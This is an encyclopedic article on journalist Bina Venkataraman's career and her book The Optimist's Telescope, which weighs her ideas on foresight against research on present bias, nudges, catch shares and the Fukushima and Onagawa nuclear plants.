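# Bina Venkataraman on foresight, long-term thinking and technological risk

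## From science reporting and climate policy to writing about the future

Bina Venkataraman (born 1979) is an American journalist and former White House climate adviser who writes about why people, companies and governments neglect dangers they have good reason to expect. Her best-known work, *The Optimist's Telescope: Thinking Ahead in a Reckless Age* (Riverhead Books, August 2019), argues that people can become less short-sighted. She later ran the opinion pages of the Boston Globe, whose editorial board attacked the federal response to COVID-19 during her tenure. At the Washington Post, she wrote a column about the future, and her subjects included artificial intelligence. She left the Post in August 2025 and now works for a philanthropic fund.

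### Newsrooms, laboratories and the White House

Venkataraman started in newspapers. Between 2006 and 2010, she worked on the science desks of the New York Times and the Boston Globe and earned a master's degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Her Globe stories covered energy, science, medicine and the environment, according to *Venkataraman to step down as editorial page editor of The Boston Globe* (Ahmed, 2021). She also reported on climate change for the Christian Science Monitor and the Burlington Free Press, a Vermont daily.

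From 2010 to 2019, Venkataraman was director of global policy initiatives at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center tied to Harvard and MIT. She also served as senior adviser to Eric Lander, who led the institute and co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that writes reports for the president. She co-wrote council reports on science and mathematics teaching in schools (2010), advanced manufacturing (2011) and drug development (2012). According to SXSW's speaker biography, *Bina Venkataraman*, she also advised the council on the Ebola epidemic and on getting cancer therapies to patients.

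Venkataraman moved from advising to governing after Barack Obama won re-election. In *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking*, a profile from about 2020, she recalls hearing the president name climate change among the top four priorities of his second term and deciding that she "wanted to be more than an advisor." From 2013 to 2015 she took leave from the Broad to serve as senior adviser for climate change innovation in the White House, where she worked on the first presidential climate action plan. Much of her job was preparing for damage already on its way. She built partnerships among companies, communities and public agencies to get ready for heat waves, droughts and coastal storms, and helped open the government's climate data to entrepreneurs and developing countries.

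Publishing data and convening partners make the most sense if people fail to act because they lack information. Venkataraman came to think that much else was holding them back. On her website, she credits the climate work with teaching her "firsthand why people don't think ahead." She is more specific and more self-critical in the profile, where she says that leaders who cared about the climate, herself included, often talked about it badly, because a warning of doom can lead people to turn away and live as if there were no tomorrow. She gives this as one reason for writing the book. She was recalling this after the book came out, and her account may simplify what happened. But it fits the order of her jobs. She had reported warnings, then helped draft them, and then faced the difficulty directly when she tried to get towns and firms to act on them.

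Alongside this work, she has taught in MIT's program on science, technology and society since 2011, and she has also taught at the Kennedy School.

### The Globe and the Post

The Globe named her editorial page editor in September 2019, after a search of more than a year, and she took over in November. Editorial page editors at American newspapers oversee the editorials, which state the paper's own view, and usually come up through political journalism. Kennedy (2019), in *The Boston Globe makes an unconventional hire to run its opinion pages*, noted how far she was from the "politics-and-powerbrokers style" of her peers and expected more science in the pages, especially on what to do about climate change. Mohl, of the Massachusetts news site CommonWealth Beacon, saw less of a break, because a former Obama official with degrees from Brown and Harvard looked to him like "a perfect fit for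 the Globe's lefty editorial page." These readings are compatible, since Kennedy was describing her training and Mohl her politics.

When she took the job, Venkataraman said she wanted to include more of Boston's voices in the pages and help readers through the 2020 election, goals that had little to do with the long term. Two presidential impeachment trials, the pandemic, the killing of George Floyd, the attack on the Capitol and a mayoral race then took up much of her time as editor. Two of the page's editorial series became Pulitzer Prize finalists in those years. In January 2022 she gave up the editorship but stayed as editor-at-large, advising on the launch of The Emancipator, a joint venture of the Globe and Boston University modeled on nineteenth-century abolitionist newspapers.

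The Post offered her a job closer to the subject of her book. In December 2022 David Shipley, who ran the paper's opinion section, announced that Venkataraman would join as a columnist "to write about the future" (Ahmed, 2022, *WaPo Opinion makes three editorial hires*). She was the first to hold the title columnist of the future, and later became the paper's first editor-at-large for strategy and innovation. She was still at the Post on June 20, 2025, when she appeared as Opinions editor at large on The Washington Post's podcast episode *Lonely?* (2025) to talk about AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance.

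Venkataraman left the Post two months later. *About Bina*, the biography on her website, and the Pulitzer Center's *Bina Venkataraman* both date the end of her role there to August 2025. Profiles that still present her as a Post columnist are out of date.

Why Venkataraman left the Post is not public, and her biographies give no reason. Other opinion writers were leaving at the time, but the timing is the only evidence that her departure was connected to theirs. Jeff Bezos, the owner, had decided in February 2025 that the opinion section would advocate "personal liberties and free markets," and Shipley, who had announced her hiring, left over the decision. A buyout program followed, with a deadline at the end of July. *The Exodus from the Washington Post* (2025), a long account in the Columbia Journalism Review, names more than twenty people who were leaving or had left, including several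 columnists, but not Venkataraman.

She is now chief investment impact and strategy officer of a philanthropic fund, which she does not name. She says it invests around the world in an "information ecosystem" that will serve the public "in the age of AI." She also teaches editors from many countries, in Pulitzer Center courses, to cover AI in ways that hold its makers and users to account, according to Shorenstein Center's *Bina Venkataraman*. AI, which she first wrote about at length as a columnist, is now a large part of her work.

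### Forecast and foresight

The book is about why governments and companies so often fail to prepare for the future, even though they have climate models, actuarial tables and disease surveillance, and know more about what is coming than any generation before them. WBUR's *With So Many Tools To Predict The Future* (2019), a radio interview from the autumn the book was published, took its title from that question.

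Venkataraman's answer depends on the difference between "forecast" and "foresight", words that people often use to mean similar things. A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen. Foresight, in her sense, is the ability to imagine possible futures, judge them and act now because of them. In *The Optimist’s Telescope*, a review for a book-summary service, Meyer similarly describes a person with foresight as someone who anticipates what might happen and then works to bring about the best of it.

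A coastal town with a good flood map has a forecast. It shows foresight only if its council imagines the flooded streets, compares what would happen with a sea wall, with relocation and with neither, and then spends money this year on the wall or on relocation.

Foresight is also harder to evaluate than a forecast, which anyone can score later by checking whether the predicted event happened. A town that builds the wall and then has thirty dry years may have wasted its money, or it may have sensibly insured itself against a flood that didn't come. People who act on a warning may also prevent the outcome, making the original forecast wrong. It is therefore hard to prove that an institution thinks ahead or that a particular method improves foresight.

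In a 2019 WWFM radio interview, *Looking At Earth's Future Through 'The Optimist's Telescope'*, Venkataraman describes showing people a decision tree of what follows if we do one thing and what follows if we do another. She argues that people who hear only a prediction of disaster, without those choices, see nothing they can do and stop listening.

This is also why she calls herself an optimist, though the word seems at odds with her subject. Knight Science Journalism (2019) reported that she told a seminar at MIT that optimism, for her, means having choices. She does not mean that she expects things to turn out well. In the profile, she also says she is an optimist because she is committed to improving the future, whatever the odds.

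An argument she had in September 2019 illustrates this definition. The novelist Jonathan Franzen had written in the New Yorker that people should give up hope of stopping climate change and put their effort into preparing for catastrophe. Venkataraman replied in the Washington Post, agreeing that the trajectory of warming was dangerous and that preparation, which had been her job in the White House, was necessary. But she rejected the advice to stop fighting emissions and called the defeatism behind it "more dangerous than denial." They disagreed partly about a forecast, whether cutting emissions can still make a difference, and partly about how a frightening forecast affects the people who believe it. The second is a question of psychology that neither writer could settle with temperature records.

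### Pigou's telescope and present bias

The economist Robert Frank, in a New York Times review that WWFM excerpted, traces the telescope in the book's title to the British economist A. C. Pigou, who remarked in 1920 that people have a faulty "telescopic faculty." Pigou thought a pleasure due in ten years is as large as the same pleasure today and only looks smaller because it is far away. On this view, people neglect the future because they misperceive it.

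Pigou used the image of the telescope to describe a defect, but Venkataraman treats the telescope as an instrument that people can pick up "to scan the horizon and see what's possible," as she puts it in the profile. In a passage that Frank quotes, she writes that we have to conjure the future in our minds, whereas we can often feel in our guts what we want today. If that is right, imagining the future better should help, and much of her case depends on whether it does.

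Pigou's remark covers any tendency to value things less the further in the future they are. Economists now distinguish a narrower fault, present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards and costs, beyond any steady discount for delay. The following example comes from standard economics, not from Venkataraman.

Suppose someone values an immediate reward at its full amount and any delayed reward at 0.7 times its amount, however long the delay. If they can have $100 today or $110 next week, they value the $100 at 100 and the $110 at 0.7 × 110 = 77, so they take the $100. If both offers come a year later, at 52 and 53 weeks, both are delayed, so they value the $100 at 70 and the $110 at 77, and they prefer the $110.

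In both cases, waiting one more week brings an extra $10, yet the person chooses differently. If they plan today to wait for the $110, then in 52 weeks, when the $100 is available immediately and no longer discounted, they will change their mind and take it, even though the offers are the same and they have learned nothing new.

A person can be impatient without reversing their preference in this way. Suppose a second person multiplies the value of a payment by 0.9 for each week of delay. Next week's $110 is worth $99 to them, so they take $100 today. They also prefer the earlier payment when both are a year away, because $100 in 52 weeks is worth about 41.7 cents to them now and $110 in 53 weeks about 41.3 cents. Each extra week of delay shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the ranking never changes. This second person cares far less about next year than the first does, but their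 preferences stay consistent, so they won't break their own plan.

The first person's preference reverses whenever the smaller, sooner reward is between 70% and 100% of the larger one. If the larger reward is $110, that means any sum between $77 and $110. Below $77, even the present-biased person waits.

Frank notes at the start of his review that birds often choose a small portion of food now over a much larger one after a brief delay. This could reflect present bias or a very steep but constant discount rate, and we can't tell which from a single choice. His other opening example, the drinker who wakes up wishing they had drunk less, is a better candidate for present bias because the same person judges the same evening differently in the moment and from a distance.

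Present bias is also narrower than short-sightedness, because it concerns how a person trades off their own rewards at different times. Acting on climate change means paying now for benefits that go largely to others, many of them not yet born, and someone could consistently refuse to pay because they don't care enough about those people. Another Washington Post essay that WWFM excerpted attributes the problem to this lack of concern, explaining that empathy fades with distance in space and time. It reports that most Americans would back energy-saving policies only if these cost a household less than $200 a year. Venkataraman herself also complains about incentives, such as quarterly earnings for executives and ribbon cuttings for politicians. An executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's profit can neglect the next decade even if their preferences are consistent over time, and imagining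 the future won't change the terms of the bonus.

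## The Optimist's Telescope (2019): why people ignore the future and what helps

Venkataraman thinks people neglect the future because of how communities, businesses and institutions are designed, not because they are short-sighted by nature. In her 2019 TED talk, *The power to think ahead in a reckless age*, she points out that humans chart the stars and sow seeds for later harvests. They can do this because of what some scientists call "mental time travel," the ability to vividly imagine oneself or one's community in a particular future situation. She names three mistakes that keep people from using this ability: what we measure, what we reward and what we fail to imagine.

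Her examples usually start with someone being warned. When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, she says in the talk, health officials had early signs and models of how it might spread. They failed to imagine that it would, and acted too late. More than 11,000 people died. She tells a similar story about herself in GBH's *An Optimistic Vision of the Future* (2019). She went hiking without tick repellent in a part of New York where she knew Lyme disease was widespread, found a rash on her leg and did nothing. Eight months later her knee swelled up, and she needed intravenous antibiotics.

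In both stories, people may have ignored the warning because they judged the danger unlikely, for reasons that looked good at the time. Her rash lacked the bullseye of a tick bite, and every Ebola outbreak before 2014 had killed a few hundred people at most. In hindsight, it is hard to know whether people who ignore a warning made such a judgment or failed to imagine the outcome.

Imagining a future outcome takes effort because people have to assemble the scene from remembered episodes and even films, as Venkataraman explains in Metacast's *Bina Venkataraman on Effectively Thinking Ahead* (2020), a podcast interview. She mentions surveys from many countries in which most people looked no more than fifteen years ahead. Employers make thinking ahead harder when they overload their staff and then reward people for handling crises rather than preventing them.

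She follows these causes from small groups to large ones in three parts of three chapters each, on the individual and the family, businesses and organizations, and communities and society. In a coda, she draws five lessons: judge progress by more than short-term targets, exercise the imagination, attach quick rewards to distant goals, resist immediate temptations, and push for institutions that plan ahead.

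Reviewers mostly liked the book's case. Robert Frank, in the New York Times review that WWFM excerpted, called Venkataraman "deeply informed about the relevant science." A less enthusiastic blog post, Milo and the Calf's *Venkataraman's The Optimists Telescope* (2020), describes the stories as new but most of the ideas as familiar to anyone who reads popular behavioral economics. That criticism is fair for the advice to individuals, but much of that advice is familiar because it comes from published psychology, which also means that other researchers have tested it.

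### When the measure replaces the goal

In the extract from the book that Time published, Venkataraman describes how near-term metrics, which are quickly available measures, can crowd out long-term goals. A friend of hers joined a step-counting contest at work to get healthier. When her team fell behind, the friend added an afternoon walk that took her past a bakery, where she always bought a pastry or two. Venkataraman calls this "dashboard driving", watching the gauges so closely that you might steer off a cliff. She thinks such numbers influence people because of availability bias, the tendency to take most seriously what we can sense now, which for the friend was her step count rather than her health in old age.

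The other examples in the extract involve different errors. People shivering in Washington in the winter of 2014 could read their thermometers correctly and still learn nothing about the planet's average temperature, which that year was the highest recorded up to then. Drivers who bought SUVs when gas got cheap mistook a temporary price for a lasting one. Venkataraman also writes that parents who welcome a $2,000 child tax credit may miss larger losses from the 2017 tax law. That claim is partly a disputable forecast about the law, so a better metric wouldn't settle it, though one would help the friend with the pastries.

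Venkataraman still wants people to measure, but with metrics closer to their goals. She suggests counting minutes of brisk walking, or working out what a house will cost over decades and not only each month. In the book she also quotes the political scientist Dan Honig on when numbers work (passage reproduced on a leadership blog by McKinney, 2019, *The Optimist's Telescope*). Honig thinks metrics suit a simple, concrete goal such as building a road. For something like educating children, he would have managers use their judgment. That has a drawback too, because a manager can use judgment to excuse almost any result.

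### Meeting an older self

If people ignore the future because they can't picture it clearly, adding detail should help. According to Knight Science Journalism, Venkataraman told her MIT seminar that people prepare for a threat more easily when they hear specific, colorful details, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kirkus Reviews highlighted her suggestion that weather forecasters show images of past disasters when they predict a storm.

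Kahneman's work also gives a reason to be cautious about detailed scenarios. In 1983, he and Amos Tversky described asking one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood with the same toll. People rated the California scenario as more likely, which cannot be right, since every flood in California is also a flood in North America. Detail makes a danger more believable partly by making it seem more probable than it is. That may be acceptable when people underrate a well-documented risk, such as a hurricane on the Gulf Coast, but it is a poor way to decide which of several risks to spend money on.

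The experiment Venkataraman describes most fully tested whether people would save more for retirement after seeing an older version of themselves. Hal Hershfield, a psychologist at UCLA, and colleagues reported it in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011). About 50 students put on virtual reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror. Some saw themselves at their current age, and others saw a version aged to about 70 that copied their movements. Each student then divided an imaginary $1,000 among a retirement fund, a checking account, a gift and a special occasion. Students who saw their older selves put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others.

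That experiment had a small sample, and participants spent pretend money minutes after looking in the mirror. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, including Hershfield, ran a much harder test in *Saving for Retirement* (2023), with about 50,000 bank customers in Mexico. Customers who had the chance to see an aged photograph of themselves were about 16% more likely to pay into their pension, but very few people in either group did so. The effect seems real but much smaller than the laboratory result suggested.

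Venkataraman also recommends writing a letter to one's future self, or to a child, to be opened in fifty years. She has used such letters for her own decisions. The evidence for this method is thinner. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people chose to exercise more often after researchers prompted them to think about themselves 20 years in the future, but this is a short-term result about one habit.

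What people imagine matters as well as how vividly they imagine it. In the podcast interview, Venkataraman advises cheerful people to also imagine some bad futures, and anxious people to imagine some good ones. But according to getAbstract's review, she warns in the book that people who consider several scenarios tend to ignore those they dislike.

One technique that may help is "prospective hindsight," which she credits to Deborah Mitchell of the Wharton School. You assume that an outcome has already happened, such as a failed dinner party, and list the reasons for it. You might find that the mix of guests matters and the weather doesn't. In experiments that Mitchell published with two colleagues in 1989, people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Having more reasons is useful, but the experiments did not show that it improved people's decisions.

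### Savings with a lottery ticket attached

Imagination makes a distant reward feel larger, and another approach is to add a quick reward. In the TED talk, Venkataraman calls this second approach "making the long game pay now," and in *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking* she gives the example of plans that link lotteries to savings accounts.

Economists call these accounts prize-linked savings. Suppose 10,000 people each deposit $500 at 2% interest. An ordinary bank would pay each of them $10 a year, or $100,000 in all. A bank with prize-linked accounts would instead use the $100,000 for ten prizes of $10,000, drawn during the year. Each saver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a prize, so the average payout is still $10, and nobody can lose their deposit.

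It is less clear why this should appeal to an impatient person. A draw next month is still in the future, so someone with present bias in the strict sense would discount it just as they discount the interest. The immediate reward must be the fun of having a ticket. People also tend to give long odds too much weight, which alone could make a small chance of $10,000 more attractive than a certain $10. If so, the accounts work by using that tendency rather than by curing present bias.

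Savings accounts that offer prizes do seem to work. *Can Gambling Increase Savings?* (2022), by Cole, Iverson and Tufano, studied a South African bank that offered savers a monthly chance to win a million rand. People who joined raised their total savings by about 1% of annual income, a 38% increase from the average level. They had chosen to join, however, and may have been planning to save more anyway. In Mexico, Gertler, Higgins and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of 110 bank branches would run a temporary prize scheme. Customers at those branches opened 41% more accounts than customers at the others. They also continued to use the accounts more after the prizes ended, so a habit started by a temporary reward can last.

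South Africa's scheme ended in 2008, after a court ruled that it was an illegal lottery. Although this remedy works on individual psychology, a saver can't adopt it alone, because a bank has to offer the account and the law has to allow it.

### Deciding before the temptation

For the book, Venkataraman interviewed professional poker players at a $1.5 million tournament in Las Vegas. To win, players have to accept losses without trying to win everything back at once. She told Francis in *Short-Term Decision Making Is Destroying Us. Here's How to Truly Plan Ahead* that some of them decide beforehand how they will respond to particular situations, such as facing a rival who irritates them.

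She connects this habit to research by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer on "if, then" plans. "If the waiter brings the dessert menu, then I will order coffee" ties a definite action to a definite cue, which a goal like "I will eat less sugar" doesn't do. The person makes the decision while calm and only has to recognize the moment when it comes. This helps people who forget, hesitate or get distracted. It may do less for people who see the menu, remember the plan and want the cake, because the plan doesn't make the dessert less attractive or add a penalty for eating it.

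Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for such a simple technique. Larger field trials have found smaller effects. *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 3,272 employees of an American company that offered free flu shots. Every employee received a letter listing the clinic times, and some letters also had a space to write down the day and hour the employee planned to go. About 37% of the employees whose letters had this space got the shot, compared with 33% of those who received the plain letter.

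A flu shot takes one visit, and forgetting is probably a bigger obstacle than temptation. Exercise is closer to the problem that interests Venkataraman, because the temptation to skip it returns every day. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks. The planners did not go more often than the others. Venkataraman told Francis that advance plans have "a high rate of success" against temptation. That holds for many small studies, but these two trials suggest that plans are more dependable for a single errand than for a daily struggle.

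### The marshmallow test

People who believe that some of us are born impatient often cite the marshmallow test. In the 1960s Walter Mischel and colleagues at Stanford began offering young children a choice between one treat now and two if they waited. Some waits lasted 15 or 20 minutes, and about a third of the children held out that long, according to an account on The Mail Archive. Mischel wanted to learn what makes waiting possible, but the test became famous because the children who waited longer got higher test scores as teenagers.

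Later studies found that link to be weaker. In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018), Watts, Duncan and Quan used data on more than 900 children, while the original link to test scores rested on a few dozen. They concentrated on children whose mothers had not finished college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This correlation was half the size of the original, and it shrank by a further two thirds when they controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. In *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes* (2024), Sperber, Vandell and colleagues followed 702 of the participants to age 26 and found that the test did not strongly predict achievement, health or behavior.

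The work by Watts and colleagues was already in print when *The Optimist's Telescope* came out. In the 2020 Podbean podcast *How To See Into The Future With Bina Venkataraman*, interviewer Michael Bungay Stanier introduced the test as problematic but illustrative and discussed its flaws with her. When Venkataraman explained the test, she repeated the link to later success and then moved on to culture, without saying how much smaller the link had become. The omission does little damage to her argument that waiting depends on circumstances. If an early test predicts little about a child's future, there is less reason to think that patience determines that future.

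Her evidence about circumstances is better. In one experiment she describes, children waited longer after researchers gave them T-shirts in a group color and told them that the others in their group had waited. She also cites a comparison of German children with the children of Nso farmers in Cameroon. Lamm, Keller and colleagues reported in *Waiting for the Second Treat* (2018) that about 70% of the Nso children waited for a second puff-puff, a local pastry, while 28% of the German children waited for a second treat.

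Trust is one possible reason. The psychologist Celeste Kidd suggests in KUNC's *So It's Just You and a Marshmallow* (2018) that strict and consistent Nso parents may teach their children that adults keep promises. Kidd had earlier tested the role of trust with 28 American children. An adult promised each child better art supplies, then either brought them or came back with an apology. In the marshmallow test that followed, children who had received the supplies waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three. Eating the marshmallow at once is sensible if you doubt that a second one is coming, so children who don't wait aren't necessarily impatient.

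A later study supports Venkataraman but complicates the Cameroon result. CU Boulder (2022) reports that children in Kyoto waited three times longer for food than for gifts, while children in Boulder, Colorado, waited nearly four times longer for gifts than for food. Culture clearly matters, but if children learn to wait for particular things, patience with a pastry may reflect manners at meals and needn't carry over to saving money or protecting a river. Venkataraman hopes for a broader kind of patience. After visiting a Quaker school, she called for more places where people of different beliefs can "practice patience together" (quoted in Graf 2021, *Launchpad to Imagination*).

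### From one person to a society

These experiments changed individuals' behavior, mostly by modest amounts and for a short time. Whether they support claims about a whole society depends partly on how individual choices combine.

The effects of some individual choices add up across a population. If a government sent the planning letter about flu shots to 100 million people and it worked as well as it did at the company, four million more people would get vaccinated. But nudges usually have smaller effects when governments use them than in published experiments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published experiments on such nudges with 126 trials by two American organizations that run them for public agencies. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the agencies' trials. An increase of 1.4 points would still mean 1.4 million more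 vaccinations, which is excellent value for the small cost of printing.

A sea wall is different because a homeowner can't usefully build just the few feet in front of one house, however clearly they picture the flood. Similarly, someone who cuts their own emissions bears the whole burden but gets a share of the benefit too small to notice, and their neighbors are in the same position. Imagining the future better could worry them all more without making them safer, unless it also changes what they are willing to do together.

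The person who benefits also changes. Hershfield's students could see their own faces in the people they were saving for, but nobody can do that with a stranger living in 2100. Venkataraman wants people to treat fisheries and aquifers as heirlooms. Her example in the TED talk is a dilruba, a string instrument made for her great-grandfather, which she regards as hers to look after and pass on. *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) provides some support. People who were asked to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them then gave more of a possible bonus to an environmental charity. But giving up a few dollars once is much easier than accepting higher energy bills for thirty years.

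Matthew Hutson, in a Washington Post review excerpted by Book Marks, concluded that readers need only be realists with an imagination, whether they want to lose a few pounds or avert climate catastrophe. That is plausible for weight loss but less so for climate change. The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein argue in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022) that behavioral scientists, themselves included, spent too long on fixes for individuals and so drew attention away from changes to rules and taxes. The getAbstract reviewer also finds it unclear whom Venkataraman is addressing. Ordinary citizens can take her advice, but the investors and politicians who most need it probably won't.

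Venkataraman told Francis that people who act alone have a marginal effect, and the last of her five lessons is about institutions. The experiments support her belief that short-sightedness varies with circumstances, which is reason enough to try changing the circumstances. They offer much less support for the idea that a population with better imaginations would govern itself better, because the experimenters measured savings, flu shots, gym visits and minutes of waiting, but not votes. In the Francis interview, she suggests how better imaginations might lead to better government, by urging people to do these exercises while deciding whom to vote for.

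## Making institutions plan ahead: her proposals and the pandemic, 2019 to 2022

Electing people with more foresight helps little if their jobs reward them for ignoring it. In an interview with Scott (2020), in *Crazy Times, Sane Decisions*, Venkataraman recalled that a business leader would answer her White House warnings about drought and wildfire by saying that shareholders and the board "hold me accountable for what I do in the quarter." Willpower wouldn't help much, because an executive who spends this year's profit preparing for a drought years away may lose the job to someone who won't.

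Venkataraman's remedy is institutional foresight, a convenient name for the rules, incentives and habits that make an organization or government weigh distant consequences. She thinks people can build it. According to Knight Science Journalism, she set out in the book to debunk the belief that people will inevitably ruin whatever they share.

### Choosing a slower measure

In *Bina Venkataraman on the Planet as a Shared Heirloom*, an episode of the podcast At Distance, Venkataraman proposed replacing short-term metrics with milestones. A drug company, for instance, could judge its managers by whether a trial had enrolled its patients rather than by that week's share price. Boards, investors and ministries would have to act first, because they set most targets.

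A new measure can mislead as badly as the old one. Companies that make small loans to poor households in India have often cited high repayment as evidence that their loans are sound, but a borrower can keep a perfect record by taking a second loan to pay off the first. CGAP's *All's Well That Repays Well* reports that the average client's dues more than doubled between 2012 and 2016, almost certainly faster than incomes grew. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, lenders had near-perfect repayment until late 2010, when the government restricted debt collection after reports of suicides among borrowers. Most borrowers then stopped paying. CGAP wants lenders to examine each household's cash flow instead. This is sensible but slow, and lenders that do it will lose customers to those that don't unless a regulator requires it of all of them.

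Measures work better when the people being measured can act on the results immediately. Venkataraman gave GBH the example of British doctors who prescribed too many antibiotics. Overuse breeds resistant bacteria, but the harm comes later and falls mostly on other doctors' patients. Prominent officials sent the doctors letters saying they were doing worse than their peers, which gave the doctors an immediate reason to care.

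Hallsworth and colleagues tested such a letter in England and published the results in the Lancet in 2016. They randomly chose about half of 1,581 practices with high prescribing rates, and the chief medical officer wrote to the doctors there that 80% of practices in their area prescribed less. Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter prescribed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.3 at those that didn't. This 3.3% reduction amounted to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions, for the cost of postage. England's family doctors were prescribing more than 30 million antibiotic items a year, so the letters removed roughly 0.2% of a year's total.

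A similar trial in Australia later cut prescribing by as much as 12% over six months. But researchers in Switzerland sent regular feedback to half of 2,900 doctors for two years and found no overall reduction. A health ministry risks little by trying this approach, but it can't count on the Australian result.

### Giving fishermen a stake in next year's fish

Venkataraman also wants institutions to pay people now for protecting the future. In her TED talk, she describes the Kansas farmer Wes Jackson, who worked with scientists to breed perennial grains whose deep roots hold the soil. Because farmers need an income in the meantime, they also raised the grains' annual yields and looked for companies that would make beer and cereal from them. Progress has been slow, and Kernza, the best known of these grains, still yields only about a quarter to a third as much as ordinary wheat and grows on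 a few thousand acres in the United States.

Her larger example is the catch share, which she says more than 30 North American fisheries use in some form. As the Environmental Law Institute's *Catch Shares* explains, the government sets a science-based limit on the total catch and gives each fisherman or community a secure portion of it. Owners can sell their shares, lease them or leave them to their children.

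Suppose the catch limit is 5 million pounds of fish a year and one captain owns a 2% share, or 100,000 pounds. Regulators cut the limit to 4 million pounds for five years to let the fish recover, so the captain lands 100,000 pounds less over that period. If the limit then rises to 7 million, the captain can land 140,000 pounds a year, 40,000 more than at the start, and makes up the loss in two and a half years. Without shares, other boats might have taken those extra fish. A captain who is about to retire gains too, since a buyer will pay more for a share in a growing stock.

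The share gives a captain a reason to support a strict limit and to want everyone else held to it. Inspectors still have to enforce the limit, because a captain who secretly lands another 1,000 pounds keeps all of it and bears only 2% of the damage to future catches.

Red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico show how hard it is to tell which part of a policy produced a result. Commercial boats there have fished under catch shares since 2007. The Spokesman-Review reported in November 2025 that the Gulf has up to three times as many red snapper as scientists estimated in 2009, and credited catch shares. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Gulf of Mexico Red Snapper Need Continued Protection* (2016) credits federal catch limits under a rebuilding plan that also began in 2007, and expects full recovery only by 2032. Better counting may account for some of the increase, because a large survey published in 2021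 found many fish in places that earlier assessments had hardly covered.

Comparisons across fisheries help a little to separate the effects of catch limits from those of catch shares. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) found that catch shares slowed the race to fish in the United States, so crews no longer had to land their catch in a few weeks. Essington (2010) compared North American fisheries with and without shares and found that shares made catches and fish populations steadier from year to year but changed their average levels little. So the catch limit probably protects the fish, and shares make it easier for crews to work within that limit.

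Catch shares may also make the catch limit easier to defend. Weekend anglers in the Gulf had no shares and repeatedly exceeded their part of the limit. In 2014 a group of commercial fishermen, who had once raced each other for snapper, sued the federal fisheries agency for allowing this and won. Their demand for stricter enforcement is much what Venkataraman would expect of long-term investors.

The policy disadvantages people who own no shares. A critic writing for Saving Seafood argues that its only sure result is a smaller industry, in which "quota barons" pay crews laborers' wages or lease out fishing rights that the first owners got for free. An excerpt on Macmillan's website from a journalist's book describes the policy as privatization of the oceans. A government could auction the shares or limit how many one person may own, but the fishermen whose support it needs would like that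 plan less.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami into two nuclear plants. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, but the reactors at Onagawa, which was closer to the epicenter, shut down safely, and residents fled there for shelter. In the TED talk, Venkataraman credits the engineer Yanosuke Hirai, who fought in the 1960s for a higher site because he knew that a tsunami in 869 had flooded his hometown shrine. She calls this keeping the memory of the past alive.

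The heights of the two sites explain most of the difference. Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric, built on ground 14.8 meters above the sea. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a meter, which left the site at 13.8 meters, and the water rose to about 13. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) had cut a 35-meter bluff down to 10 meters for the four reactors that flooded. Waves of around 14 meters put about four meters of water over that ground and flooded most of the emergency generators.

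The Onagawa plant escaped the tsunami by about 80 centimeters, but seawater got into a basement and disabled some cooling pumps, and the earthquake cut four of the plant's five outside power lines. Local geography also helped. In the town of Onagawa, where the valley funneled the water, the waves reached 50 to 65 feet (15 to 20 meters), according to surveys cited by Boston Review. Waves that high would have flooded the plant's site too. The tsunami killed 827 people in the town, nearly a tenth of its population, according to The Japan Times (2016).

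An engineer with a long memory got the Onagawa plant onto high ground, and Tohoku Electric's later research showed how much the plant needed that height. The company at first expected tsunamis of about 3 meters there. It raised the estimate to 9.1 meters in 1987 and 13.6 in 2002, after its own researchers had studied sand left by the tsunami of 869. Venkataraman credits "the foresight of just one engineer," but including the company's research would support her argument about institutions better.

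Tepco's engineers also planned around a past disaster, but they originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for the Chilean tsunami of 1960, which had produced the highest water on record at a nearby port, only 3.1 meters. Remembering disasters only helps if people look back far enough, and a recent, mild one can make them feel safe. Tohoku Electric restarted one of Onagawa's reactors in October 2024, behind a new wall 29 meters above sea level.

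### Rehearsing a disaster

Leaders can act out a disaster when nobody remembers a real one. Venkataraman told GBH that role-playing games help politicians and executives develop "imaginative empathy" for people in a future crisis. An agency or company has to organize the game, senior people have to attend, and someone has to fix the problems it reveals.

American officials and experts had rehearsed a pandemic more than once before COVID-19. *We Predicted a Coronavirus Pandemic. Here's What Policymakers Could Have Seen Coming* (Brannen and Hicks, 2020) describes how a Washington think tank asked a group of experts in October 2019 to work through the spread of a new and highly contagious coronavirus. The federal health department had just finished a much bigger exercise, Crimson Contagion, in which a simulated flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. During that exercise, agencies argued over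 who was in charge, and states couldn't get enough supplies. Officials recorded these problems, many of which recurred a few months later in the real pandemic.

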